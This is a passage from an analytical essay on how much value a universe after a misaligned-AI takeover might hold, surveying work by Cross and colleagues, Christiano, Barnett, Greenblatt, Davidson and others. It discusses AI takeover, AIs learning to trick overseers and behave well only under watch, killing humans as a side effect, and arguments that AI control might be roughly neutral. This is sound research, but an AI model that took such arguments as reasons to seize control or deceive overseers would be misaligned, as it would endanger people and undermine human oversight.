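Cross and colleagues prove that in any world with finitely many states, if people regard none as perfect, a test that lets an agent disagree with them about even one state can pass a catastrophic agent. Perfect states make the test easier to design, because a catastrophic agent has to undervalue all of them and also overvalue a bad state. If people regard a tenth of all states as perfect and distinguish at least three levels of value, a test that allows disagreement about no more than a tenth of states will rule out catastrophic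 agents.

Another model describes the world by a list of numbers, such as the positions of atoms in a box. The test samples states at random, and an agent passes if its values differ from people's by more than a small tolerance in only a small fraction of them. However small the tolerance and the fraction are, some catastrophic agent passes. The proof starts from human values and adds a spike at the worst state, so that the agent likes that state best. The spike can be so narrow that random sampling hardly ever hits it, but an agent with unlimited power will find it. It is odd for an agent to share human values almost everywhere yet like the worst state best, and Cross and colleagues agree that such an agent is "not particularly natural".

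*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, the researchers' less technical account of their work, mentions that a test limiting the disagreement at *every* state would exclude the worst agents. If f and g are never more than 0.01 apart, the agent's favorite state is at most 0.02 worse than the best one by human standards. The account calls it doubtful that anyone could guarantee this in practice, because a tiny local change in the agent's values is enough to break the condition. Still, the phrase "slightly different goals" seems too vague for the fragility claim, because a difference that is small on average can be disastrous even though one that is small at every state does little harm.

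The last model is the closest to Yudkowsky's essay. Human value depends on a list of attributes, and more of any attribute is better if the others stay the same. Cross and colleagues cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who found conditions under which leaving one attribute out of an agent's objective always leads to catastrophe. In the new model the agent cares about every attribute, and differs from people only in how much of one it would give up for another. It will therefore end up on the frontier, where getting more of one attribute means accepting less of another. Cross and colleagues prove that some agent of this kind will drive human value down to η or below if and only if some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people.

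Their example is an agent that buys the ingredients and prepares the meals for a restaurant. It cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. Its budget is fixed, so better ingredients mean fewer meals. For every point on the frontier between meals and satisfaction, some agent likes that point best. One agent serves as many meals as it can, with no customer satisfaction, even though it would prefer satisfied customers if that didn't mean serving fewer meals.

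How much people lose depends on the shape of the frontier as well as on the agent. Suppose people weight satisfaction twice as heavily as the number of meals, the agent does the reverse, and each attribute runs from 0 to 1. If the frontier is a quarter circle, the agent's choice is worth 80% of the best outcome by human standards. If the frontier is a straight line, the agent gives up all satisfaction, and its choice is worth 50%. Human value falls to the lowest possible level only if the frontier has a shape that Cross and colleagues call "not terribly natural".

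Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that catastrophic values can pass these tests, not how likely training is to produce them. To calculate a probability, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible set of values. The natural assumption that simpler values are more likely doesn't settle this, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe the values. They note that the choice of language can make the probability of a given set of values as large or as small as one likes.

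The models are also a poor guide to whether M is *zero*. A catastrophic agent in these models brings about the worst possible state, which might be far worse than an empty universe. The railway agent deliberately causes a crash, which an AI that makes squiggles would have no reason to do. And the results assume that the agent optimizes without limit and is never corrected. Cross and colleagues suggest that designers might avoid the problem by building AIs that optimize less hard, for example by choosing at random from the best few percent of available actions.

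### Whether human successors would do any better

The extremal Goodhart argument isn't specific to machines, and Carlsmith asks whether it applies to other people's values too. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with blissful lives in a simulation, and these are two of Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, agree about most everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who want the least suffering. But if they could optimize a universe, the classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss and the negative utilitarians would leave it empty. Even the classical utilitarians might split over which pleasure is best, and each faction would then think the others were wasting the galaxies they controlled.

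Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that a person could trust only their present self with the future, since even reading a book might change their values a little. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and doesn't think Yudkowsky does. Carlsmith expects that a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. If so, the argument must fail for humans for some reason, and that reason might also apply to an AI.

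People might come to agree if they thought for long enough. *Convergence and Compromise*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, considers whether powerful people would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. If so, even a global dictator might have a good chance of producing a mostly great future. Carlsmith calls this kind of convergence a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

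Yudkowsky's argument also depends on why people would converge, if they would at all. It works only if they would converge because they share a biology and an upbringing. In that case an AI would not converge with them, except to the extent that it has learned from people. If they would converge because every careful thinker eventually discovers the same moral truths, a superintelligence might discover them as well, and M could be close to A.

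Another possibility is that human disagreements are mostly milder. Carlsmith cites the writer Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples involve quite specific sorts of slight difference. Each deletes a whole component of human value. Many human disagreements are about how much weight to give things both sides care about, and in the restaurant example an agent with the weights reversed still achieved 50% to 80% of the best outcome. But some AIs may also differ from people in this milder way. Elsewhere Carlsmith imagines an AI that has learned slightly distorted versions of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. It isn't obvious how hard such an AI would have to optimize before the distortions ruined everything.

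Even if people's values weren't similar, they would have another protection, because no one person has ever controlled everything. If people and their successors divided the galaxies among themselves, and a tenth went to those who share your values exactly, you would get at least a tenth of what you could have hoped for, even if the rest were worthless to you. Several misaligned AIs could also divide the universe, but if one made staples and another made thumbtacks, the result would be no better than if a single AI had made paperclips.

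### A tiny fraction of the best future

Yudkowsky isn't consistent about how much value a single omission would destroy. *Value is Fragile* says that the future "becomes null", while *In Praise of Boredom* says only that we would lose "most" of its expected value. A future that lost most of its value might still keep a tenth. If R is 0.5, that would raise p* from 50% to 56%, whereas keeping only a millionth would leave it at 50%.

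Arguments about fragility usually compare the AI's universe with the best one possible, but M is measured against A, which is what people and their successors would actually achieve. Forethought's *Better Futures* uses an illustration in which the future, if humanity survives, has only 10% of the value of the best feasible one. If A were that low, a misaligned AI's universe worth 1% of the best feasible future, which most people would call almost nothing, would be worth a tenth of A.

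Fragility therefore lowers A as well as M. If value is so fragile that even small differences between people are ruinous, we should expect most human futures to be nearly worthless too, and we have no particular reason to think that M is a negligible fraction of A. The argument puts M near zero on this scale only if an AI's goals would lead to a much greater loss of value than other people's goals would, and that depends on how alien the AI would be.

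## The argument that the AIs' own lives and aims would have value

People who think value is fragile mostly judge a misaligned AI by what it would do to the galaxies, but the AI itself might matter too. If its life went well, or if the things it wanted were worth having, M could be well above zero even if no human got what they hoped for.

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* gives two reasons why it could be good for AIs to spread through the universe and achieve their goals. The AIs might share our preferences, or they might flourish on their own terms and we would be right to be glad for them. He focuses on the first possibility and considers the second a plausible "plan B". If forced to guess, he would say that AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover 25% of the expected value that people lose by building an unaligned AI, but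 he says more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%. If R is 0.5, an M of 0.25 raises p* from 50% to 67%, and an M of 0.9 makes building the better bet at any risk of takeover.

Christiano calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction left the universe empty, the gamble would be worth 0.9 on the scale where A is 1, so the standard is demanding. An AI whose universe was worth half as much as ours would fall far short of it, even though that universe would be far better than an empty one.

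In this essay and the debate that followed, "unaligned" means only that an AI doesn't share human preferences. The term covers both AIs that people put in charge on purpose, whose universe would count toward A, and AIs that seize control, whose universe would count toward M.

### Children and corporations

Christiano describes a common intuition that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, because real AIs are unlikely to want anything as dull as paperclips. He suspects that people have this intuition because they think of AIs as their children. He finds it just as accurate to think of them as corporations, and imagines an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe doing some machine equivalent of maximizing profit.

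Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines how a company might gradually lose most of its connection to anything outside making money. The company makes car batteries so that a parent can eventually drive a child to soccer practice. Its owners replace the inventor with an algorithm that optimizes battery design, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with a superintelligent program for running businesses. Each change increases profits but also removes someone who had purposes of their own.

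Christiano doesn't predict this outcome. He says neither analogy is remotely accurate, and that a company's pursuit of profit might even be valuable in itself, though that is hardly obvious. But the comparison shows that people could make an AI and train it to be useful without its goals being good.

Christiano also distinguishes between being a moral patient and having preferences that we would be glad to see satisfied. A human tyrant is a moral patient, but we would not be glad to see his preferences satisfied. Christiano worries that compassionate people will argue, correctly, that we should care about the welfare of AIs, and will then come to be happy with whatever the AIs decide to do. Companies will be able to make AIs optimized to seem sympathetic. He finds it easy to imagine an AI with PepsiCo's goals that is better than people at seeming human, in a world where anyone who doubts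 it looks like a monster. He also worries about the opposite mistake, since people are quite capable of being terrible to creatures that deserve their sympathy.

Christiano thinks an AI's preferences matter much more for the long-run future than its experiences do. An AI that controls the universe decides what nearly all of it will contain, and its own experiences may be a very small part of that. In a discussion with readers of the essay, he considered an AI that wants a lot of some object that happens to be conscious. He still expected little value to result, because nobody would be designing the objects to have good experiences.

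### Giving control to a simulated civilization

Christiano offers a counterexample to the view, held by many alignment researchers, that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. In it, humans simulate Earth and rerun evolution until an intelligent species appears and builds a civilization. When that civilization is slightly less advanced than ours, the humans show it the real world and hand over control. The simulated people might live a thousand times faster than we do, so they would soon overtake us. Because they run on computers, an ecological disaster wouldn't hurt them much, and they would be better placed than we are to keep up with any AI they built.

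Christiano argues from the golden rule that letting a simulated civilization out and giving it our planet might be decent. If we were the simulated civilization, we would want the people outside to let us out. If every civilization followed this plan, each would give up its own planet and get a new one in somebody else's world. That seems better for everyone than a 10% chance of extinction.

However, selfish civilizations would keep their own planets and accept new ones too. Christiano therefore suggests that the simulators test whether a civilization would itself be willing to hand over control, and release only those that would. For humans, he thinks it might be enough to simulate individuals and groups making the relevant decisions, rather than a whole modern world, without ever running more than 100,000 people. Part of this reasoning is a form of acausal trade, but he thinks it should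 also persuade people who care only about the effects of their own actions, because they might themselves be in a simulation that tests for kindness and releases them only if they are kind.

Readers pointed out that a civilization willing to hand control to anyone is no better than one picked at random. The simulators would therefore have to find one as selective about its successors as they are, which means predicting how aliens would judge other aliens. One reader thought this might be about as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano was more hopeful, because people who could rerun evolution could also rerun the aliens' decisions under many conditions.

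He describes the scheme as hideously intractable and "completely insane". He uses it to argue that if even one AI built without any attempt at alignment would be a good successor, there are probably many more, and we should try to find out which ones they are. This seems right, but we learn little about M from it. The simulated people evolved, and evolution is the reason Soares expected more from aliens than from AI. No company builds AI by rerunning evolution on a simulated Earth. One reader also objected that we would trust such a civilization only because we expected its values to resemble ours, so it would be aligned in every way that matters.

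Christiano thinks that even people who knew how to build a good successor should prefer an aligned AI, because they could then think for longer and hand over control later if that still seemed wise.

### Barnett's case for neutrality

Matthew Barnett goes much further than Christiano in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). He argues that on the total view, aligning AI with human preferences may be roughly neutral, which would put M close to A.

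He begins with the point that the total view counts welfare equally, whoever has it. If welfare consists of satisfied preferences, then AIs' preferences count as much as humans' do. Alignment research changes what AIs want, but powerful AIs will probably get what they want whether or not they are aligned. Someone who cares only about total welfare therefore needs a further reason to prefer aligned AIs.

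One such reason would be that unaligned AIs are less likely to be conscious. Barnett sees no contradiction in a civilization of conscious paperclip maximizers who enjoy making paperclips. People already get satisfaction from goals that look arbitrary from outside, such as owning a luxury wristwatch. He suspects that consciousness arises naturally in any sufficiently sophisticated mind, and gives octopuses as evidence. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, though their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If they are, consciousness evolved at least twice, in brains that share almost no structure. He adds that most theories of consciousness describe it as a kind of information processing, which both animals and machines could do.

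The octopus is better evidence about animals than about AIs. In the discussion below Barnett's post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested that a brain has to learn and think in the same place at the same time, and that pleasure and pain may have evolved to make this possible. The usual training method for AI separates learning from thinking. A network produces its answers, and a separate procedure then adjusts it, so the network never receives the reward as something it could feel. Shah gave about a 20% chance that something like this is right, and called the number very made-up.

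Barnett's next premise is that AIs won't be as alien as the paperclip maximizer. Developers train them largely on human writing, which is full of human ideas about what is worth having. He accepts that an AI could understand those ideas without caring about them. But he expects real AIs to have preferences similar to those in their training data, and sees little reason to think they would be as random as a wish for paperclips. Soares disagrees, and expects training to leave few traces of human values. Experiments on existing models provide some evidence about who is right.

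Barnett's last premise is that people show few signs of wanting to fill the universe with happy beings. If they did, aligned AI would do more for total welfare. Few people accept the total view. Birth rates are falling, and no country has tried the drastic measures that a strict believer in the total view might recommend. When people breed conscious creatures in large numbers, they mostly do it for food. Most people would also rather keep wild places natural than use them for something like data centers full of happy digital minds. AIs without that attachment to nature might create more welfare than people would.

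Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their resources on their own comfort and wealth and on their families. Whether the AIs working for them are conscious would then depend mainly on whether conscious workers are cheaper to run. The same would hold in an economy run by unaligned AIs, so he sees no reason to expect more consciousness in one case than in the other.

If M were about equal to A, and A were greater than R, building superintelligence would be better than permanent restraint, however high the risk of takeover. Barnett draws the milder conclusion that the total view does not clearly favor or oppose alignment. He supports alignment research because it would protect people alive today, but he is less sympathetic to slowing AI down, because those people would have to wait for its benefits.

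### Value created on purpose

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied below Barnett's post that it mostly missed the important considerations. He thinks the vast majority of future value will come from people deliberately trying to create it, with very little arising incidentally.

He expects economic production to use only a tiny fraction of the universe's computing power. Only part of that fraction would run minds that matter morally, and those minds would be built to do a job, not to have wonderful lives. A computer designed to support the best possible lives could produce far more value from the same energy. So whether the workers in a chip factory are conscious matters far less than what the owners of the galaxies do with the chips.

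To estimate how strong this argument is, suppose that devoting the whole reachable universe to the best possible lives would be worth 100 units. Suppose also that an ordinary economy uses 1% of its resources to run conscious workers, whose lives contain 1% as much value as the best possible lives for the same resources. If everything goes to an economy like this, the workers' lives, which are its by-products, are worth 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 units. The table assumes that the AI's universe contains only these by-products, that people devote some share of their resources to creating good lives, and that R is half of A.

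| Share people devote to good lives | M as a fraction of A | p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none, always build |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 55% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 51% |
| 10% | 0.001 | 50% |

With these made-up numbers, Barnett's conclusion holds only if people devote almost nothing to creating good lives. If they set aside one part in a thousand, they create ten times as much value on purpose as they do by accident.

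Greenblatt expects them to set aside much more than that. Many of the richest people already give large fractions of their wealth to what they say is altruism, and he guesses that these fractions will grow. People will also have a very long time to reflect, with advice from minds much smarter than theirs. Even if altruists are a minority, they could have a large effect by trading. Suppose the people who hold 10% of the wealth want to do as much good as possible, and the rest compete for status. The rest may mainly want scarce things, such as land on Earth or the most attractive stars. Ordinary galaxies would then be cheap, and the altruists could buy most of them.

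Greenblatt thinks selfishness doesn't favor either side, since some humans and some AIs will waste their share of the universe. For him, the comparison depends on how much the morally serious ones on each side would do. He expects thoughtful humans to converge substantially toward something like his own views, but expects much less convergence between himself and AIs. He thinks current training methods could leave AIs with complicated and somewhat messed-up values that ignore things we care about.

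It wouldn't be enough for the AIs to mean well, either. Greenblatt guesses that if two agents both try to create good experiences, what one does with the same computing power might easily be worth a hundred times less by the other's standards. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, gives an example from population ethics. Critical level theories hold that adding a happy life makes the world better only if that life is above a certain level of welfare. A universe that is ideal on such a theory might achieve about 1% of what is possible on the total view, which aims to maximize total welfare, if the most efficient way to do that is to create huge numbers of barely happy lives. A critical level theorist might regard the total view's ideal universe as actively bad.

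Greenblatt said his points don't make a strong case that unaligned AIs would create less value than people. He was arguing about where to look for the value, and his own estimate of M is well above zero.

### Barnett's answer

Barnett replied that Greenblatt had drawn the wrong distinction. Barnett uses "consumption" to mean agents using resources to satisfy their own preferences, including the preference to be happy. He argues that selfish happiness can be as optimized as altruistic happiness, because an AI that gives itself an extremely intense good experience adds as much value as one that creates another mind to have that experience. He also withdrew any suggestion that most of the value would come from minds doing economic work. He finds that plausible, but says his argument never depended on it.

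This weakens the calculation above, which assumed that everything an AI does for its own sake has little value. An AI that wanted bliss and used every star to get it would create an enormous amount of bliss. Greenblatt answered that selfish agents tend to be few. There are about 10¹⁰ humans, and however lavishly they live, they would probably turn galaxies into welfare very inefficiently. The same would be true of selfish AIs unless they also wanted to create many more AIs. He also doubts that AIs will want experiences at all. Given current training methods, he thinks they are more likely to want particular outcomes in the world, as a paperclip maximizer does.

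Barnett thinks a huge population of AIs could produce more welfare than a small population of very rich humans, even if each AI consumed much less. He also asks why Greenblatt expects people to reflect for so long and then act on their conclusions. I find this his most persuasive question, because so much of Greenblatt's estimate of A depends on the answer.

Bentham's Bulldog shares the doubt about people. The essay compares a world optimized according to the right values, one optimized according to a compromise among reasonable values, and an "unguided" world like today's. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that each is worth less than a tenth of the one before, and that we get an unguided world if humans stay in charge. If an AI's universe were also unguided, M could be close to A because both would be below 1% of what was possible. Bentham's Bulldog proposes handing most decisions to AIs that reflect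 carefully on ethics, but only after a period of testing and strong evidence that they aren't scheming. People would have chosen these successors, so a successful handover would increase A. Bentham's Bulldog also worries that amoral, profit-maximizing AIs could gain control of most of the world's resources.

Shah offered a simpler reason to prefer human control, which is that you know your values would be represented. In Shah's example, a million sets of values are compatible with humanity's basic moral concepts, and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. An aligned AI gives your values a weight of one in a thousand. An unaligned AI draws its values at random from the million, so yours get an average weight of one in a million. Human control is therefore a thousand times better from your point of view.

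Barnett replied that the total view isn't just one arbitrary possibility among a million, because creating lots of good experiences is a simple idea that any conscious being might think of, much as separate civilizations might each think of building pyramids. He also argued that, by Shah's reasoning, ordinary generational change would be bad too, since nobody knows what our great-grandchildren will value and utilitarianism barely existed as a cultural force 500 years ago. Shah answered that he has far more in common with future humans than with an unaligned AI. He thinks some humans become utilitarians because people feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and he expects many AIs to lack at least some of these.

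They also meant different things by "unaligned". When Barnett said that developers put AIs under strong pressure to be altruistic and kind, Shah replied that this sounded like successful alignment. An AI that shares most of our values because its makers worked hard to instill them is a poor guide to what an AI that has overthrown its makers would value.

### Takeover as evidence of bad values

M depends on the values of the AIs that would seize control, which may differ from those of a typical AI. Tom Davidson discusses this difference in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), which compares how bad a takeover would be if carried out by an AI or by a human with AI's help.

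Davidson starts with the average case, which favors AI. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and people still often benefit from behaving badly. Developers, by contrast, can watch an AI constantly during training and try to reward only good behavior. He finds current models nicer, more patient and more honest than most people. Critics reply that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because it would know that good behavior is rewarded. If they are right, good behavior is weak evidence of what the AI would do once nobody could stop it.

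Even if AIs have better values than people on average, the AIs that seize power could have worse values than the humans who do, because we are less sure what AIs' values would be. Suppose we score values so that humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If both follow a normal distribution and only those scoring below −1 would seize power given the chance, the humans who seize power average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.8.

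Davidson thinks this kind of model exaggerates the effect. Whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on how much it respects the law, other people's property and their wish to stay in control, and less on what it wants the universe to contain. Someone with excellent goals but no scruples might still try to take over. Davidson therefore regards a takeover as strong evidence that developers failed to make the AI cooperative, but only moderate evidence that they did worse than expected at giving it good goals. They may still have partly succeeded at the latter.

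In a separate exchange with Barnett, Greenblatt said a takeover would be strong evidence that people had failed to make desirable AIs. He described an AI that spends the equivalent of 100 million years predicting low-quality web text, then goes through heavy selection for results, which teaches it to trick its overseers and pursue reward ruthlessly. He said this was somewhat worse than he expects. Barnett didn't think takeover was strong evidence, and noted that evolution and human society also reward deception.

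Davidson has a similar worry that future AIs may learn mostly from tasks that a computer scores automatically, such as games and programming problems. He suggests this could produce drives such as a wish to make progress minute by minute and a dislike of seeing the clock show that a task is running late. An AI that filled the galaxies to satisfy drives like these might create almost nothing of value. But he expects developers to continue some training in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and an AI that also had this training might waste large parts of the universe while still creating a great deal that people would recognize as good.

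A human takeover could also be terrible. People willing to seize the world are more likely to be narcissistic or ruthless, and they might torture others out of sadism or revenge. Davidson thinks an AI would be less likely to do that. He also expects a superintelligence to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, though a ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them just as well. Overall, he leans toward thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

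That ranking doesn't determine how large M is, because a human dictator's universe might be worth very little. It mainly affects A, since an aligned AI could help a dictator. Suppose a free society's universe is worth 1, a dictator's is worth 0.2 and an AI's is worth 0.3. If there is a 20% chance that an aligned AI would serve a dictator, A falls to 0.84 and M rises from 30% to about 36% of A. This change matters much less than whether the AI's universe is worth 0.3 or 0.003.

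### Consciousness, good lives and the wish to create more of them

People who defend the AI's universe often conflate the claims that the AIs would be conscious, that their lives would go well, and that they would choose to create more good lives. Any of these could be true without all of them being true. The table adds the claims one at a time, using the same invented economy as before, with people devoting 10% of their resources to good lives.

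| The AI's universe | M, if A = 1 |
|---|---|
| Nobody is conscious | 0 |
| AI workers are conscious, but their lives are neither good nor bad | 0 |
| AI workers have mildly good lives | 0.001 |
| The AI isn't conscious, but devotes 1% of its resources to creating good lives | 0.1 |
| The AI devotes everything to creating good lives | 10 |

On the usual form of the total view, consciousness adds no value by itself. It makes welfare possible, and that welfare could be good or bad. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* defines a welfare subject as roughly a being whose life can go better or worse for it, and treats whether such a being must be conscious as a further question. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, perhaps it need not be. Barnett notes that on this view his argument hardly needs the premise about consciousness. But the number of minds then matters. A single AI that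 turned every galaxy into paperclips would be only one welfare subject, however well satisfied its preferences were, and it isn't clear why their satisfaction should count for more because it involved more galaxies.

Mogensen also points out that some of what we owe other people is based on respect, not on promoting their welfare. We might owe AIs something similar. That could affect how we ought to treat them, but it wouldn't add to M, because the total view counts only welfare.

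If AI workers had good lives, M would be positive but probably small, for Greenblatt's reason. But they would live in whatever way suited the work, and that could be unpleasant, as it can be for animals raised for meat. Fear or stress, for example, might help a mind do its work.

The wish to create good lives adds far more, even if it takes up only a small part of the AI's attention. An AI doesn't need to be conscious to have this wish. An unconscious AI that had absorbed some human ideas about value from its training data might fill a few galaxies with happy people. In the table, such an AI devoting 1% of its resources to good lives does a hundred times as much good as an economy of contented AI workers.

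Barnett's argument is strongest in the bottom row. An AI that cared only about creating good lives would produce ten times as much value as people would, so even a 1% chance of such an AI adds 0.1 to M. A chance that small is very hard to rule out, but equally hard to establish, and the same multiplication applies to a small chance of an AI that creates misery on purpose. In practice the estimate depends on how likely a takeover is to leave an AI that wants only to create good lives, which we can't learn from the octopus and the wristwatch.

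## Value through what the AI leaves to humans or trades away

Even if the AI's goals are worthless by human standards, its universe could still contain something good. The AI might leave people some of the resources, or use some to make something another civilization wants, in return for a favor.

### The cost of sparing people

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt expects an AI that expands its industry as fast as possible to kill everyone as a side effect, perhaps by boiling the oceans, unless it has some reason not to. It could avoid this by moving people into shelters first. He thinks that would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. On Ord's figures, a year's delay would put about four of the 20 billion reachable galaxies out of reach. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might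 take even fewer resources.

Greenblatt gave an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cared about them a little or because somebody else would give it something in return. He thought there was about a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay mattered, might be racing other AIs, or might never get around to such a minor aim. It might also kill people to make the takeover easier. Overall, he guessed that a takeover would kill about half of all people, with a 25% chance of extinction. In the discussion below *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he later gave only a 35% chance that the AI would itself care enough about people to spend one ten-billionth of its resources on keeping them alive.

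Christiano has defended similar odds by pointing to humans. People spend far more than a millionth of their resources protecting creatures too weak to demand it, and humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed. He therefore finds it strange to be confident that AIs would care a million times less, especially AIs trained to imitate people.

Yudkowsky replies that we shouldn't expect an AI to spare Earth just because doing so would take few of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap for Earth, it would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't send people $77 just because they ask. The comparison is a little unfair, because there are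 eight billion people and Arnault could afford to give $77 to only about 2.2 billion of them, while humanity would be a single, conspicuous case for the AI.

A reader of Greenblatt's notes illustrated the difficulty with a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that cared slightly about people would still destroy Earth if it cared more about the galaxies it would lose by waiting.

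Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent will spend a small fraction of its resources however many it has. He thinks people often care this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to spare anyone. Another reader thought a superintelligence probably wouldn't have the human habit of ignoring how much is at stake, because that habit would damage its other abilities.

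Soares expects any weak preference about humans to be distorted, so that keeping the people who already exist isn't the best way to satisfy it. He might pay $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understand friendship. An AI might likewise use the few resources it set aside for humans on something it liked better. Christiano thinks this makes kindness sound harder than it is. When people try to help a creature and it objects, they usually try something else, and it doesn't take a deep theory of anyone's preferences to see that they would rather not die. The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to expect that an AI would keep people alive but warp them into something it preferred, in which case their survival might be worth very little.

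### What a small share is worth

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people will probably survive, but with only a tiny part of the universe. Their lives there could be excellent. Farmed animals suffer because people benefit from what harms them, whereas a mature superintelligence would have no use for people and so would gain nothing by treating them badly. But people could never grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge, and their civilization would run out of matter and energy sooner. One reader objected that this outcome requires the AI to value people within a narrow range, enough to keep them from dying out but not enough to give them real power.

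The AI can give up more to spare people than they receive. If it delayed by a year, it might lose four galaxies, which nobody would get because they would have drifted out of reach. People would have a planet, or perhaps a star, which is negligible on the total view.

Suppose the AI is more generous and leaves people a billionth of its resources, about four galaxies by Armstrong and Sandberg's count or 20 by Ord's. If value grows in proportion to resources, and people use their share as well as they would have used the rest, then M is a billionth of A. In general, a share s gives M = sA, which exceeds R whenever s > R/A.

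| What people would do under restraint | R, if A = 1 | p* if the AI leaves people a billionth |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on Earth | at most 10⁻²⁹ | none, always build |
| Fill the Solar System | 10⁻¹⁸ | none, always build |
| Fill the Milky Way | about 10⁻⁹ | about 100% |
| Settle other galaxies, very slowly | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| Do half as well as with superintelligence | 0.5 | 50% |

The gift removes the threshold in the top two rows, but without it the threshold would have been practically 100% anyway. A one-in-a-billion chance that the AI's universe is as bad as the good universe is good would cancel the gift's entire value.

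A small chance of a generous AI adds much more than a guaranteed billionth of the universe. A 1% chance that the AI leaves people a tenth of the universe raises M by 0.001, a million times as much. Greenblatt gives perhaps a 30% chance that an AI would be motivated enough to use more than a thousandth of its resources to keep people alive. But an AI willing to use a thousandth could keep people alive with a billionth, and may well keep the rest for itself.

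Whether a takeover kills everyone is almost irrelevant on the total view, but it matters a great deal to someone who doesn't think value grows in proportion to resources. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in the number of lives adds the same amount of value. Newberry's 10⁴⁵ lives then count as 45, a billionth of them as 36, and the 10¹⁶ lives that Earth alone might support as 16. If restraint keeps everyone on Earth, R is about 0.36 of A. If the AI is certain to leave people a billionth of the universe, M is 0.8 of A. A 25% chance of extinction lowers that to 0.6, so building is still better at any level of risk. If the AI would leave people only Earth, with the same chance of extinction, M is about 0.27 of A and p* is 88%.

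### Trading with a civilization it will never meet

The AI might also do good to get something in return. It could do this through ordinary trade, for example by selling stored copies of human minds to any aliens it met who cared about people. It could also use acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate cooperate, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do in return.

Imagine two universes that can never exchange a signal. People run one, and in the other an AI that wants paperclips is about to destroy a planet full of humans. The people would happily give up ten of their planets to save those humans, and the AI would give up one planet to get ten. If each can work out how the other reasons, the AI spares the humans and the people set aside ten planets for paperclips, even though neither can check that the other kept the bargain.

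This works only if each side's choice depends on what it predicts the other will do. Soares stresses that an AI wouldn't take part out of goodwill. If the people would make the paperclips regardless, the AI could destroy the planet and still get those paperclips.

David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) describes a version that uses simulations. A humanity that had succeeded in aligning AI would simulate many civilizations in which an AI takes over, in enough detail to fool the AI. If a simulated AI left the people on Earth alone, the simulators would reward it with ten real planets to use more or less as it liked. An AI that has really taken over then can't be sure it isn't in one of these simulations. If it thinks the probability that it is in one is q, then by sparing Earth it gains 10q planets on average and gives up 1 − q. So it should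 spare Earth if q is above 1/11, or about 9%.

Soares doubts that the successful civilizations would have enough resources to do this. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history constantly splits into branches, and humanity may succeed in some branches even if it fails in ours. But if success would have taken 75 lucky coin flips, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² contains survivors, and everything they own might not be enough to trade for a single star for the branches that failed. Matolcsi believes the odds are far better than that, and adds that the civilizations making the trade could come from branches that split from ours 200 years ago.

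Buyers might also want something other than free and healthy people. One reader of Greenblatt's notes suggested that some would prefer a pristine frozen copy of humanity, and others a pleasant zoo. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something nearly as bad for people as death. He gives a 75% chance that trade would make keeping people alive worthwhile for the AI, assuming the AI cares about such trades and nobody pays more for another outcome. Soares finds it hard to justify high odds for such a specific result.

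Matolcsi points out that even if the deal works, it is a bad one on the total view. The successful civilization could have filled ten planets with happy people, but it fills them with paperclips and gets one inhabited planet in return. The deal raises M by a trivial amount and lowers A by more.

Trade can do better than this if each side gives up something the other values more. Greenblatt suggests that civilizations may disagree about how much different universes count. Suppose our AI thinks a distant universe counts three times as much as ours, while the kind civilization that owns that universe thinks the opposite. If they swap, each gets three times as much value as it could at home. Our AI then fills our universe with whatever the distant civilization wants. If that is happy lives, M could be as large as A even though our AI wants only paperclips. Greenblatt guesses that perhaps half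 the value of a misaligned future comes from acausal trade and half from the AI's own aims.

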